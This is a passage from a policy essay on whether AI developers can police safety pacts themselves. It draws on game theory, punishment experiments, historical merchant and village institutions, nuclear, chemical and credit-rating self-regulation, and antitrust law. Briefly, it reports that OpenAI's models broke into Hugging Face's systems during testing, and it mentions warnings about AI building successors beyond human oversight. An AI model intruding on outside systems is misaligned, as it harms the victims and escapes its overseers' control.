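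The calculation assumes that D's position after the race does not depend on whether it cheated. D is more tempted to cheat if cheating makes it more likely to win, and less tempted if its managers fear that their own model could cause a disaster that ruins them too.

Game theorists call the general result behind such examples the folk theorem. The philosopher Francesco Guala (2010), in *Reciprocity*, lists three conditions that it needs in practice: a long future, a small number of players, and information that circulates freely and without error. Many arrangements can be stable in this way, and some of them are unfair. Developers could keep to a standard that favours the market leaders, as long as the others did better under it than they would if it collapsed. They could just as easily keep to a standard that is too weak to protect anybody.

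E's threat would also harm the public, because E punishes D by abandoning the standard, which leaves two dangerous models instead of one. Anthropic's earlier policy similarly allowed the company to relax its safeguards if a competitor went ahead without them. A false alarm would cause the same collapse in compliance. A temporary response would do less damage. If E detects cheating after one round and stops complying for only two, D still gains nothing by cheating when *d* + *d*² ≥ 1, which holds if *d* is at least about 0.62. But the public is still less safe for those two rounds. It would be better to punish D alone, for example by cutting off its computers, but then somebody has to take on the burden of punishing it.

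### Who pays for the punishment

Suppose that five suppliers could each stop D's release by refusing to serve it. Refusing would cost a supplier $200 million in lost sales, and a safer market would be worth $100 million to each of the five. One refusal would therefore bring the group $500 million in benefits at a cost of $200 million. But the supplier that refused would lose $100 million overall, while each of the others would gain $100 million at no cost. Each supplier would therefore prefer that another one punish D.

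The problem can remain even if punishing is profitable. If the refusal cost only $50 million, a supplier would gain $50 million by acting alone but still end up $50 million behind the suppliers that did not act. Guala separates these two kinds of cost because a punisher that gains in absolute terms may still fall behind its competitors. Falling behind is serious in a business where companies need enormous sums to keep up.

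The suppliers could also punish any supplier that fails to punish D, but someone would still have to pay to enforce that second punishment. It would also extend the boycott to a company that has broken no safety standard.

### Punishment in the laboratory

People who cared only about money would never pay to punish a stranger they will not meet again. *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments* (Fehr and Gächter, 2000) describes an experiment, run in early 1996 with 112 students at the University of Zurich, that tested whether real people do. The students played in anonymous groups of four. In each round, every player received 20 tokens and chose how many to keep and how many to put into a common project. Each token in the project paid 0.4 tokens to each of the four members, so it earned the group 1.6 tokens but left the contributor 0.6 tokens worse off. If everyone contributed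 everything, each player would finish the round with 32 tokens, compared with 20 if no one contributed.

The students played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it. When punishment was possible, players saw what the others had contributed and could then pay to reduce one another's earnings. One punishment point cost one token and took away 10 per cent of the target's earnings for that round, while ten points cost 30 tokens and took away all of them.

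| Groups | Average contribution without punishment | With punishment | Last round without punishment | Last round with punishment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New members every round | 3.7 | 11.5 | 1.9 | 12.3 |
| Same members throughout | 7.5 | 17.0 | 3.2 | 18.2 |

Participants knew which round was the last, so they could not expect punishing in that round to benefit them later. Contributions stayed high anyway, apparently because free riders expected the others to punish them out of anger. Punishment was expensive at first, and groups earned less with it than without it. By the last round, groups with fixed membership earned about 20 per cent more with punishment than without it, and groups whose members changed earned about 10 per cent more.

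This is encouraging for private enforcement, but a cloud company's managers, unlike an annoyed student, have to justify the loss to shareholders, who may not share their anger at D. The cost of punishing also matters. Guala cites experiments in which punishment no longer raised contributions significantly once it cost the punisher more than a third of what it cost the target. At that ratio, a supplier that lost $200 million by dropping D would need to cost D at least $600 million.

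The Zurich results also do not hold everywhere. Herrmann, Thöni and Gächter (2008), in *Antisocial Punishment Across Societies*, ran a similar game with 1,120 students in 16 cities, keeping the same groups together for ten rounds. Each token spent on punishment took three from the target. In some cities, players punished people who had contributed at least as much as they had just as harshly as they punished free riders. Revenge seems to be one reason, since players were more likely to punish such contributors just after being punished themselves.

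When students could punish each other, average contributions ranged from 5.7 tokens out of 20 in Athens to 18 in Boston. Punishment raised contributions in 11 cities and made no significant difference in the other five. Groups contributed less in cities where students punished cooperators more, with a rank correlation of −0.90.

Students punished cooperators more in countries where the rule of law was weaker and people disapproved less of things like tax evasion. Herrmann and colleagues conclude that informal punishment works alongside good legal institutions rather than replacing them. A comparison of sixteen groups of students cannot show causation, and differences in general trust between strangers might explain both correlations. But if the conclusion is right, informal punishment is most useful where good legal institutions make it least necessary, and successful experiments in Boston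 or Zurich may be weak evidence that private enforcement would work without a state.

### Retaliation and disagreement

Neither experiment let players respond directly to whoever had just punished them. *Punishment and Counter-punishment in Public Goods Games* (Nikiforakis, 2004) added a stage that did. In groups that changed every round, players retaliated against a quarter of 136 punishments. The published version, *Punishment and counter-punishment in public good games* (Nikiforakis, 2008), reports that cooperators became less willing to punish free riders. Cooperation broke down, and groups earned less than groups that could not punish at all. Engelmann and Nikiforakis cite evolutionary models suggesting that punishment is less likely to raise a group's earnings, even in the long run, when people can retaliate.

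D could retaliate in many ways. It could move its business away from a supplier that had criticised it, publicise faults in a rival's model or hire away the staff who ran the tests. A small certifier would have more to fear from D than D would from the certifier.

Feuds can start even among people who are not vindictive. In *Punishment and disagreement in the state of nature* (2019), the philosopher Jacob Barrett uses evidence from punishment experiments to reconsider Hobbes's and Locke's views of life without government. He concludes that people need government mainly to keep the peace among those who disagree about morality, rather than to control the wicked and the relentlessly selfish.

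Barrett's conclusion applies well to AI developers. A company that knows it cheated may accept a penalty and reform. But if D sincerely believes that its safeguards are adequate, it will see the same penalty as an attack by competitors and feel entitled to retaliate. Two enforcers may also punish opposite conduct. One might boycott a developer for letting anyone download its model, because criminals could misuse it, while another boycotts a developer for keeping its model closed, because that gives one company too much power. Each would think it was enforcing a moral rule. More zeal would make things worse, since both would punish harder. The enforcers lack a known judge, which Locke also thought was missing from the state of nature.

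D and E have less to argue about if they have both accepted a numerical threshold and the same test beforehand than if each has promised "adequate" safeguards. Talking also helps. Guala reports experiments in which groups earned much more when members could communicate, whereas punishment alone often destroyed as much as it saved.

### How small societies punish

Guala doubts that people outside the laboratory rely much on punishment that leaves the punisher worse off. He accepts that the experiments measure real motives, but he objects that researchers have treated them as showing how societies without governments maintain cooperation. Anthropological evidence indicates that people in small societies instead mostly use gossip, ridicule and exclusion, which do the punisher little harm. In one record of 171 episodes of punishment in Botswana, only 2 per cent involved physical confrontation,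 and none of those led to serious injury.

He retells an episode among the Mbuti, who hunt in the forests of the Congo by hanging nets in an arc and driving animals into them. A man named Cephu secretly placed his net in front of everyone else's and caught the first animal. The others mocked him, called a meeting and told him he was free to leave if he thought himself too important to hunt as an equal. Cephu's band was too small to hunt alone, so he apologised and gave up the meat. The others lost almost nothing by punishing him, because they acted together, so he could not retaliate, and they ate the meat they took. One of them later brought him some food.

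A joint response to D might similarly require little from each company that takes part. It would work less well if D owned enough computers to carry on alone. Cephu's clan eventually left to join another group of hunters, and a developer could likewise move to suppliers that scrutinize their customers less.

Guala admits that anthropologists have few precise figures on how much people give up to punish others, so he cannot rule out that they sometimes give up a good deal. Still, the evidence makes it risky to rely on their doing so. The private systems that have lasted for generations were mostly set up so that nobody had to make a large sacrifice.

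### Merchants, diamond dealers and villagers

*Contract Enforceability and Economic Institutions in Early Trade* (Greif, 1993) studies the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who traded around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They needed agents in distant ports, who could easily steal the goods or lie about the price. According to Greif, the merchants hired one another as agents, spread news of cheating by letter and refused to hire a cheat until he had compensated his victim. Each merchant had a selfish reason to join the boycott, because an agent whom nobody else would hire had little future income to lose and would need higher pay to stay honest.

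Merchants at the medieval fairs of Champagne often traded with strangers. In *The Role of Institutions in the Revival of Trade*, Milgrom, North and Weingast (1990) model how a private judge, known as the law merchant, could keep them honest without the power to force payment. The judge keeps a list of traders who have ignored judgments against them. Before a deal, a trader can pay a small fee to check whether the other party is on the list. Only traders who have checked may bring a complaint later, which gives everyone a reason to pay the fee. A trader with an unpaid judgment can no longer expect honest treatment from anybody, so paying the judgment usually costs less than ignoring it.

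New York's diamond dealers have used a similar method in modern times. *Opting Out of the Legal System* (Bernstein, 1992) describes how they trade valuable stones on a handshake. Members of the Diamond Dealers Club must take their disputes to its arbitrators instead of suing. The club can fine, suspend or expel them, and it tells diamond exchanges around the world about members who do not pay what they owe. A dealer with a bad reputation may have no other trade to go to.

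*Governing the Commons* (Ostrom 1990) collects cases in which local people managed shared pastures, forests and water for generations. Guala describes a similar case in Trentino, northern Italy, where more than two hundred villages adopted charters for their common land between about 1200 and 1800. The charters forbade families to sell their grazing rights and required a large majority to admit a newcomer, so people expected their grandchildren to share the pasture with their neighbours' grandchildren. Guards kept a third of every fine they imposed. A local court settled disputes, and everyone had to attend regular meetings, where news of offences spread.

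None of these groups lived entirely without a state. The economic historians Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie argue that the Maghribis also used public courts and that the counts of Champagne provided courts and protection at the fairs, though Greif has defended his account of the Maghribis. New York courts can enforce the diamond club's awards, and in Trentino the state kept physical punishment for itself. Ostrom also describes fisheries and irrigation schemes whose users failed to cooperate. The cases are good evidence that private bodies can handle most daily enforcement, but weak evidence that they can do so without a state.

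### Testing frontier AI against the same conditions

| Condition | How the older groups met it | Does frontier AI meet it? |
|---|---|---|
| Members expect to deal with one another for a long time | Villagers inherited grazing rights; traders depended on future business | Doubtful |
| Membership is small or clearly limited | Clubs and villages controlled who could join | Only among the leading American companies |
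| Accurate news of a breach travels fast | Letters, lists of offenders and paid guards | For some breaches |
| Exclusion is costly to the offender | A cheat lost his trade or his pasture | For developers that depend on others for computers |
| Punishing is cheap or profitable | Honest agents cost less; guards shared the fines | Rarely for suppliers, and perhaps too much so for rivals |
| Members accept a common way to settle disputes | Arbitrators, private judges and village courts | No |
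| Victims belong to the group or deal with it | The cheated merchant or the neighbour whose pasture suffered | Mostly no |

The short horizon may be the hardest problem to fix. In June 2026 Anthropic disclosed that Claude wrote more than 80 per cent of its internal code, and warned that AI might be approaching the ability to build its own successors without meaningful human oversight, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. A developer that expects this may think a lead of a few months could settle the race, and that belief weakens the threat of future punishment even if it is wrong. American developers also fear losing the lead to China, whose openly downloadable models are catching up. A club of American companies cannot expel Chinese developers that never joined it.

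Some breaches are easier to detect than others. When OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, Hugging Face found and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own testing, as Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Detection was fast compared with the time between model releases, but it depended on a victim with the skill to notice. If D secretly skips a test, there is no victim to raise the alarm. A yearly audit of a company that releases a major model every two months could miss such a breach for six rounds. In the game with a 20 per cent chance of the race ending, the longest tolerable delay is two rounds.

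A supplier also has less incentive to maintain a boycott than a Maghribi merchant had. Hiring a boycotted agent was risky for a merchant, because the agent had less reason to stay honest. But a boycotted developer may be an excellent customer, since it will pay almost anything for computers when nobody else will sell them. The more suppliers refuse to sell to D, the more the next one can charge, so a collective refusal could collapse just as it began to harm D.

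D's competitors have the opposite incentive, because they could win D's customers by punishing it. This would help overcome the free-rider problem, much as a share of the fines encouraged the guards in Trentino, but it would also reward false accusations. The Trentino villages had a court to check their guards, whereas the signatories of the White House accord have created no tribunal to check one another. The leading developers do not even use the same thresholds for dangerous capabilities.

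The older groups could also survive a breach. A merchant who lost a cargo knew it, wanted compensation and could warn his friends. The people whom D's model might kill do not know that it failed a test, do not belong to any developers' club and could not complain afterwards. The threat of future punishment may deter D, but a single failure could be catastrophic. An enforcer would therefore have to check D's model before its release, and few of the historical systems had to work that way.

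These difficulties affect some standards more than others. If developers agree to publish a risk report with each new model, anyone can see on the day of release that D has not done so. Detection then takes one round at most, and in the game D would comply even with a discount factor of 0.72. Customers could respond by waiting for the report, with little inconvenience to themselves. A limit on secret training runs is much harder to sustain, because breaches are hard to see and each one may bring a decisive advantage. Private enforcement is therefore likely to last longest for disclosure and to fail first for the restraints that require developers to give up the most.

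### "Pacing the Frontier"

Many people inside the companies have said that they cannot slow down alone. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach, employees of the leading developers published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". It had 1,224 signatures, according to *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, a post by the blogger thezvi. Nolan reports that the signatories included Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta. Sam Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording.

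The statement asks the US government to support an international effort to develop the technical and governance tools for deliberately controlling the pace of automated AI development. It does not yet ask anyone to slow down. It says "intense competitive pressure" discourages companies and countries from slowing down on their own, which Axios describes as a prisoner's dilemma. Nolan cites experts who say the companies want neutral guidance with government backing, so that someone can verify a slowdown and hold every company to the same rules at the same time.

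Competitive pressure is a convenient excuse for companies that would rather not stop, and a rule for everyone could protect the leaders from newcomers. Developers can also pause alone when they are worried enough. Altman said the July breach had forced OpenAI to pause its training. But a short pause after a frightening accident is easier than lasting restraint while competitors catch up. Senior people at rival companies, who would have to run any private system, also asked a government for help instead of announcing one themselves, which suggests that private enforcement may need a state.

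Some enforcement tools might not require a public authority. A private verifier could detect cheating sooner if every developer gave it access. Developers could also leave large deposits with a neutral body, which would keep the money of any developer that cheated. They would still need some way to deal with a developer that refused to give the verifier access, or a neutral body that refused to return the money.

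A state could add a penalty that does not depend on the race continuing. In the game with a discount factor of 0.72 and three rounds before detection, cheating is worth about 12.5 units to D and complying about 10.7. A fine that D had to pay only while the race was still running would need to be about 4.9 units to remove the advantage of cheating, compared with about 2.5 if a court could collect it even after the race had ended. Suppliers and rivals have no leverage over D once it no longer needs them, but a court can still seize the assets of a company that has won. It can do so only if it has jurisdiction over the winner, which it may not have over D's foreign competitors.

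## What self-policing achieved in other industries

The merchants and villagers who policed themselves for generations were mostly protecting one another. AI developers would also have to protect strangers, as did the private bodies that checked nuclear plants, chemical factories and mortgage investments in the United States. All of these bodies worked within a state, but the state's role and the results differed considerably between industries.

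### Nuclear power after Three Mile Island

In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. The backlash hurt every American company that ran a reactor, including those that ran theirs well. Executives came to see themselves as "hostages of each other", a phrase Rees used as the title of the main study of their response (1994). By the end of 1979 the executives had set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), as a presidential commission on the accident had recommended.

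The companies already had a federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which could close a plant. But the NRC had traditionally let them decide how to manage their plants, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Key Reactor Accidents, Incidents, and Anomalies*, and INPO largely filled that gap. Its inspectors, some of them on loan from other operators, visit each plant and score it from 1 (best) to 4 (significant problems).

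INPO shows a plant's scores to its owner's peers but not to the public. Reliabilityweb's *Learning from the Transformation of Commercial Nuclear Power* describes a closed session each year where chief executives see a ranking from best to worst. They must attend the meeting on plant evaluations. Michael Morris, whose company ran dozens of power plants, said in Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) that he always knew what was going on at its nuclear station but knew less about two of its coal-fired units.

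A bad score also costs money. American operators insure their plants with Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by its customers. NEIL sells policies only to INPO members and uses INPO's inspections in setting premiums (Trout 2025, *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*). Federal rules require operators to insure their plants, so a company that left INPO could soon have trouble staying in business.

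The NRC, a public regulator, backs INPO's private enforcement. By the time King and Lenox published *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), INPO had twice shown the NRC its private assessment of a plant, and in one case the NRC ordered a shutdown. Trout describes how INPO got a plant owner's two top executives fired by leaking damaging information to the NRC. Rees called the regulator a "gorilla in the closet". This arrangement avoids much of Kant's objection to private enforcement, because INPO supplied the evidence and a public body, acting under a statute, ordered the shutdown.

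Peer pressure can also protect an industry at the public's expense. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, embarrassing facts about both companies began to come out in court. Other plant owners pressed the two companies to settle, according to Trout, and the case ended abruptly. People who live beside a badly run plant also cannot look up its INPO score.

The safety record since 1979 is nevertheless good, and no other American commercial reactor has melted down. This is stronger evidence of improvement if the reactors were dangerous before. Trout cites a 1981 calculation that insurers' premiums implied a serious accident about once in every 400 reactor-years (one reactor running for one year is a reactor-year). The government's own study had put the rate at once in 20,000. American reactors have since run for roughly 4,000 reactor-years, which would mean about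 ten more serious accidents at the insurers' rate and probably none at the government's. A 1992 review of actual events found that the insurers had been closer to the truth. If so, reactors have become much safer. They have also become more reliable, producing about 56 per cent of their maximum output in 1980 and 88 per cent in 2000, according to federal energy statistics.

INPO cannot take all the credit, because the NRC also tightened its requirements after the accident. Every plant came under both bodies at about the same time, so there is no comparison group of plants without INPO.

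### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

The chemical industry is a better test, because many companies stayed outside its self-policing programme. In 1984 gas from a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Between 1980 and 1990 the share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30 to 14 per cent, and polls showed that most people did not distinguish one chemical company from another. The main trade association responded with Responsible Care, a set of principles and codes that all its members had to adopt from 1989.

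The codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no limits on pollution. A company had to work towards "ongoing reduction" of waste, and King and Lenox point out that it could do so by using less paper in its offices. Each company graded its own progress and sent the association a report signed by its chief executive. One of the association's board members described the approach as a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a member that persistently ignored the codes, but it had never done so.

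King and Lenox examined whether shame, shared values and good advice could work without penalties. They used the federal Toxic Release Inventory, to which factories must report their emissions, to follow 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 companies from 1987 to 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared each facility's emissions with the level expected for its size and line of business, so that a large paint factory did not look worse than a small one merely for being large.

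Large, well-known companies were more likely to belong to Responsible Care, as were companies that polluted more than others in the same line of business. Members improved no faster than non-members. They improved more slowly in one statistical model, and there was no significant difference in another that allowed for lasting differences between companies. Emissions from the industry as a whole fell by nearly half over the period, so a member could truthfully advertise a large reduction that Responsible Care had not caused.

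King and Lenox suggest a reason for the failure. Fishermen who overfish soon have fewer fish to catch, but pollution hurts a chemical company mainly by damaging the industry's reputation, which a trade association can improve without reducing any pollution. An association of AI developers would face the same temptation.

Companies in the study chose whether to join, so if those that found it hardest to cut pollution joined to get help, the programme would look less effective than it was. *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, by Gamper-Rabindran and Finger, tries to correct for this by looking for reasons to join that had nothing to do with the plant being measured. For example, if local pressure forces Dow Chemical to clean up a plant in New Jersey, Responsible Care becomes cheaper for Dow to join, but the pressure does not directly affect Dow's plant in Louisiana. If pollution in Louisiana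 then changes, membership is a plausible cause.

Corrected estimates of the effect of Responsible Care, the chemical industry's self-regulation programme, were less favourable than the original ones. Between 1988 and 2001, members' plants did not reduce their pollution relative to comparable plants, and by some estimates they polluted 7 to 9 per cent more for their size. In the final version of the analysis, the estimated increase in total toxic pollution was about 16 per cent.

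The early record on accidents was better. The same two researchers found that membership prevented about three accidents a year for every 100 plants by one method, though fewer than one by another. An explosion damages the company's own plant and injures its own workers, while steady pollution mostly harms other people. Self-policing may have worked better where companies already had a selfish reason to be careful.

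### What outside certification added

Critics had long complained that nobody independent checked the members of Responsible Care. In 1992 an activist group telephoned 192 of their facilities with nine questions about policies that the programme required them to make public. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* (Li, Khanna and Vidovic, 2014) reports that 58 per cent responded, and that only 17 per cent of those answered every question. The association introduced reviews by other member companies in 1996. In 1998 the activists tried again, and only a quarter of the facilities were willing and able to give them the information.

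From 2005 every member had to obtain a certificate from an independent auditor and renew it every three years. King and Lenox had recommended something similar, and the change let researchers compare members with non-members before and after it. *The effects of third party certification on voluntary self-regulation of accidents* (Li and co-authors, 2018) covers 1,136 facilities from 1996 to 2010 and finds no significant effect on the number or severity of accidents. *Third-Party Certification and the Effectiveness of Voluntary Pollution Abatement Programs* (Vidovic, Delgado and Khanna, 2019) finds no discernible effect on emissions at 821 plants over the same years.

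Certification may still have had a small effect that both studies missed, but their results weaken the hope that outside audits alone will make AI developers' promises effective. Like ISO/IEC 42001 for AI, the certificate covered a company's system for managing its risks, which can be excellent even if its targets are modest. Li and colleagues note that by 2002 federal regulation had caught up with what Responsible Care required, which left the auditors less to add.

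### Credit ratings before 2008

Credit-rating agencies such as Moody's and Standard & Poor's grade how likely a borrower is to repay. Investors originally paid for the grades, but from the 1970s the agencies increasingly charged the borrowers. A bank that had bundled thousands of mortgages into bonds could choose which agency would rate them, and it could take its next bonds to another agency if it disliked the grade.

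Regulators used credit ratings to decide how much capital banks and brokers had to hold and which bonds some funds could buy. An investor might therefore want a bond with the top rating even if he doubted that the bond deserved it. An agency that withheld the rating could keep a bond out of much of the market, which is a stronger sanction than any AI evaluator has today.

The agencies seldom used it. They gave top ratings to huge quantities of bonds backed by risky mortgages, and the official American inquiry into the financial crisis found that Moody's later downgraded 83 per cent of the mortgage securities it had given its highest rating in 2006. A strict agency risked losing fees immediately, while a lenient one might not face consequences for its mistakes for years. Regulators had relied on the ratings without doing much to check them.

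Anton Leicht, an AI policy researcher, points out in The Dispatch's *Don't Outsource AI Governance Just Yet* that serious scrutiny of the agencies came only after the crash, and he fears the same delay if governments hand AI oversight to licensed private bodies. The case is a good warning about verifiers whose clients choose and pay them. It is weaker evidence against private oversight in general, because INPO is also funded by its industry, but a nuclear operator that dislikes its INPO score has no rival institute to turn to.

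### When insurers reduce a risk and when they only price it

Unlike a rating agency, an insurer pays when it is wrong. Insurance can still make the world more dangerous, because people take less care when somebody else will cover the loss. Economists call this moral hazard. In Trout's analysis, insurance improves safety only if the insurer's efforts to prevent losses outweigh the carelessness that its cover encourages. (Trout works for the insurance start-up behind the AIUC-1 certificate, though he says it did not fund the paper.)

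Insurers often price a risk rather than reduce it. Inspecting thousands of small customers costs more than it saves, so an insurer may collect premiums, wait for claims and then adjust the premiums. Competition can also discourage prevention. If an insurer pays for a customer's safeguards, a rival can offer that customer a cheaper policy because the risk is now lower, and the first insurer loses its investment. Insurers tend to exclude catastrophic risks from their policies or leave the market, as many did with terrorism after the attacks of September 2001.

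An insurer can reduce its losses without reducing harm. If victims must prove negligence, hiding the evidence may be cheaper than preventing the accident. Trout cites research on cyber insurance which found that insurers helped clients hire lawyers who buried damaging information.

Prevention is more profitable for an insurer that has a few large customers and could lose a very large sum on any of them. Insurance staff told Trout that policies above about $100 million get far more attention than smaller ones. Prevention is also more profitable when the insurer specialises in one industry and has little competition, because it then keeps the benefit of its spending on safety.

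Mutual insurers have the best record, because their members share the losses from one another's accidents. Suppose that ten nuclear operators own a mutual that would pay $1 billion for an accident at any of their plants. If one operator neglects its maintenance and its yearly chance of an accident rises from 1 to 3 per cent, the mutual's expected losses rise by $20 million a year. If all ten pay the same premium, the other nine bear $18 million of that. They would gain by paying for inspectors and by charging the careless operator more until it improved. They also know how to run a reactor, so the careless operator would find it hard to fool them.

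A shareholder-owned insurer has some of the same reasons to inspect. American Nuclear Insurers, which covers operators' liability to the public, employs nuclear engineers and adds a surcharge for worse plants. But it was already insuring the industry before Three Mile Island. Since 1975, operators had also been liable to contribute if damages from an accident anywhere in the country exceeded the ordinary insurance. Neither arrangement prevented the accident. Having to share the cost of a disaster afterwards seems to give operators only a weak reason to inspect each other's plants beforehand. The improvement came when INPO's inspections, NEIL's premiums and a stricter regulator worked together.

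### What three cases can support

| | Nuclear power | Chemicals | Credit ratings |
|---|---|---|---|
| What prompted it | Three Mile Island, 1979 | Bhopal, 1984, and falling public trust | Investors' need to judge borrowers |
| Who inspected | INPO, with staff from other operators | The companies themselves; independent auditors from 2005 | Agencies that the borrower chose and paid |
| Sanctions | Ranking before peers, higher premiums, a report to the regulator | Expulsion in theory; none in practice in the first decade | A low rating, which could shut a bond out of the market |
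| The state's part | Licensed every plant and could close it | Regulated pollution and accidents separately, and made factories publish emissions | Wrote ratings into its rules but barely checked them |
| What happened to safety | No further meltdowns; much better reliability | No gain on pollution; fewer accidents early on, with no measurable gain from certification | Top ratings for bonds that failed |

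Responsible Care had independent inspectors from 2005 but still showed no measurable gain, so independent inspection is not enough by itself. The rating agencies failed despite having a powerful sanction and state backing, so those are not enough either if the enforcer profits from leniency and nobody checks its work.

It is harder to tell from INPO's success which features an industry needs, because the nuclear industry had nearly all of them at once. Every operator belonged to INPO, inspectors examined how plants ran, executives lost money and sometimes their jobs over bad results, and the regulator could act on what INPO found. King and Lenox add that the companies were few and that regulation limited competition between them. Removing any one of these features might have ruined the arrangement or made no difference, and one case is not enough to tell which.

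Writers on self-regulation also tend to pick INPO because it succeeded and the rating agencies because they failed. An industry where self-policing achieved a little would attract less attention. The environmental policy researcher Jennifer Nash observes that trade associations have imposed environmental codes only in industries that the public already considered untrustworthy or unsafe, so even Responsible Care comes from an unusual group of industries. Andrew King's wider reading of the research, in the Tuck School of Business's *The Promise and Peril of Industry Self-Regulation?*, gives the pattern some more support. He finds that effective programmes rely on pressure from campaigners or the threat of government regulation, and judge compliance clearly and impartially.

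### Where frontier AI differs

The leading AI developers resemble the nuclear operators of 1979 in some ways. They are few, they understand one another's work, and a disaster at one could turn the public against all of them. Trout sees the Frontier Model Forum, an association that several of them founded, as an early version of the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), but thinks it has a very long way to go.

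Competition is the most obvious difference. An American electricity company in 1979 usually had a local monopoly, so it lost no customers by lending engineers to a company in another state. An AI developer that lent its best safety staff to a rival might give away the methods behind its next model. Nuclear inspectors also had decades to learn what a well-run reactor looks like, while AI developers replace their main models several times a year.

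The harm also falls on different people. A meltdown destroys the owner's reactor, and NEIL's members were insuring their own property. If a terrorist uses D's model to make a weapon, the attack will harm other people and leave D's computers undamaged. In this respect misuse is closer to chemical pollution, on which Responsible Care achieved nothing measurable, than to a factory explosion. D would have more to lose if it were liable for the deaths, but insurers might not offer enough cover to give them reason to monitor D closely. Based on conversations with insurers, Trout expects few of them to offer more than about $500 million for catastrophic AI risks unless the law intervenes.

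INPO could also rely on a regulator with the power to close any plant in its market. An AI institute that found a dangerous model at D would have no American regulator with similar power to turn to, because developers do not need a licence.

The nuclear model is even harder to apply to foreign developers. The Chernobyl disaster of 1986 strengthened opposition to nuclear power well beyond the Soviet Union. Nuclear operators responded in 1989 by founding the World Association of Nuclear Operators, whose members in many countries, including the Soviet Union at the time, review one another's plants. This is an encouraging precedent for cooperation between American and Chinese developers, but American power companies were not at risk of losing customers to a careless Soviet reactor. A foreign developer that skips the safeguards can offer its model to D's customers the same day, and if it publishes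 the model for anyone to download, no association or regulator can recall it.

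## Whether competition law lets rivals enforce standards together

Unlike the nuclear operators, AI developers compete for customers, and American courts are suspicious of competitors who agree to limit what they sell, even for a good reason. Developers could therefore owe damages to their own customers over a pact that made AI safer.

### Section 1 of the Sherman Act

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, passed in 1890, forbids every "contract, combination ..., or conspiracy, in restraint of trade". Read literally, this would outlaw most contracts, since a developer that rents a data centre for a year keeps everyone else out of it. The Supreme Court decided in 1911 that the act forbids only unreasonable restraints. Courts now identify these in two main ways:

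- Some agreements are illegal *per se*, meaning in themselves. If rivals fix prices, divide up customers or agree to produce less, a court normally condemns the agreement without hearing why they made it or what it achieved.
- Courts judge most other agreements by the *rule of reason*. The plaintiff has to show that the agreement harms competition. The defendants may reply that it also helps competition, perhaps by making a better product possible, and the plaintiff may answer that a milder agreement would have done as well.

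Suppose D and its rival E agree to delay their next models by six months. Under the rule of reason, they could offer evidence that customers buy more AI when they trust it. If the court treats the delay as simply an agreement to cut output, it will not consider that evidence.

The section applies only to agreements. D may pause alone, and a cloud company is generally free to drop D on its own, though a separate section of the act restricts monopolists. Five suppliers dropping D in the same week does not prove an agreement, because each may have acted independently for the same reason. Emails in which each supplier promised to act if the others did would prove an agreement. A court need not decide whether the refusal coerced D in the philosophers' sense.

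Felstead (2025), in *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, writes that the Justice Department, the FTC, state attorneys general and private plaintiffs can all bring antitrust suits. Private plaintiffs can recover three times their losses, and the Justice Department can also prosecute the worst cases as crimes.

### Why effective enforcement is evidence of an agreement

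A safety pact, like a price-fixing cartel, lasts if its members can detect cheating quickly and make it unprofitable, so a well-designed pact looks like a cartel from outside. Felstead (2026) points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that the features that would make a pause work also establish that an agreement exists and what its terms are.

| Feature of the pact | Why the pact needs it | What a plaintiff could use it to show |
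|---|---|---|
| A commitment to pause | Each developer will hold back only if the others do | The companies agreed to sell less |
| A duty to report failed tests to the others | The others need to know when to pause | Rivals told one another about unreleased products |
| Inspections | Secret training would otherwise go unnoticed | Each company could check that the others were complying |
| A penalty for leaving | Cheating would otherwise pay | The companies were no longer deciding for themselves |

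Vague pacts are both weaker and legally safer because they commit companies to little. In the White House accord, no company promises to hold back a model or punish another, so a plaintiff has little to challenge.

Official encouragement would not protect a stronger pact. In 1940 oil companies that had propped up the price of petrol argued that federal officials had known about the scheme and tacitly approved it. The Supreme Court held that this did not protect them, because Congress had specified how companies could obtain immunity. President Trump's remark that the developers would be "policing each other" would not protect them either.

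### A guild with its own courts

*Fashion Originators' Guild v. FTC* (1941) concerned dressmakers who wanted to stop other firms from copying their designs, which copyright did not protect. The Guild's members refused to sell to shops that stocked copies, and more than 12,000 retailers signed agreements to cooperate. The Guild sent shoppers to look for copies, audited its members' books and fined members that supplied a blacklisted shop. Its tribunals decided whether a dress was a copy, and a separate one heard appeals. The Guild performed every function of enforcement, from setting the rule to hearing appeals, and no private body in AI yet does all of this.

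The Supreme Court upheld the FTC's order for the Guild to stop. Justice Hugo Black called the Guild "in reality an extra-governmental agency" that made rules for an industry and punished violations outside the courts. The Guild had argued that copying was wrongful, but Black answered that even if every state's law treated it as a wrong, the dressmakers could not combine to suppress it. He also thought it irrelevant whether the Guild's methods were reasonable.

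So rivals who want to cut D off could prove that its release broke the Illinois act and still lose, because a breach of public law does not authorise D's competitors to punish it. They would argue that unsafe AI could kill people, whereas copied dresses do not. That might well sway a judge, but Black objected to private companies taking over a legislature's work, and his objection applies equally when the work is important.

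### Fair procedure and market power

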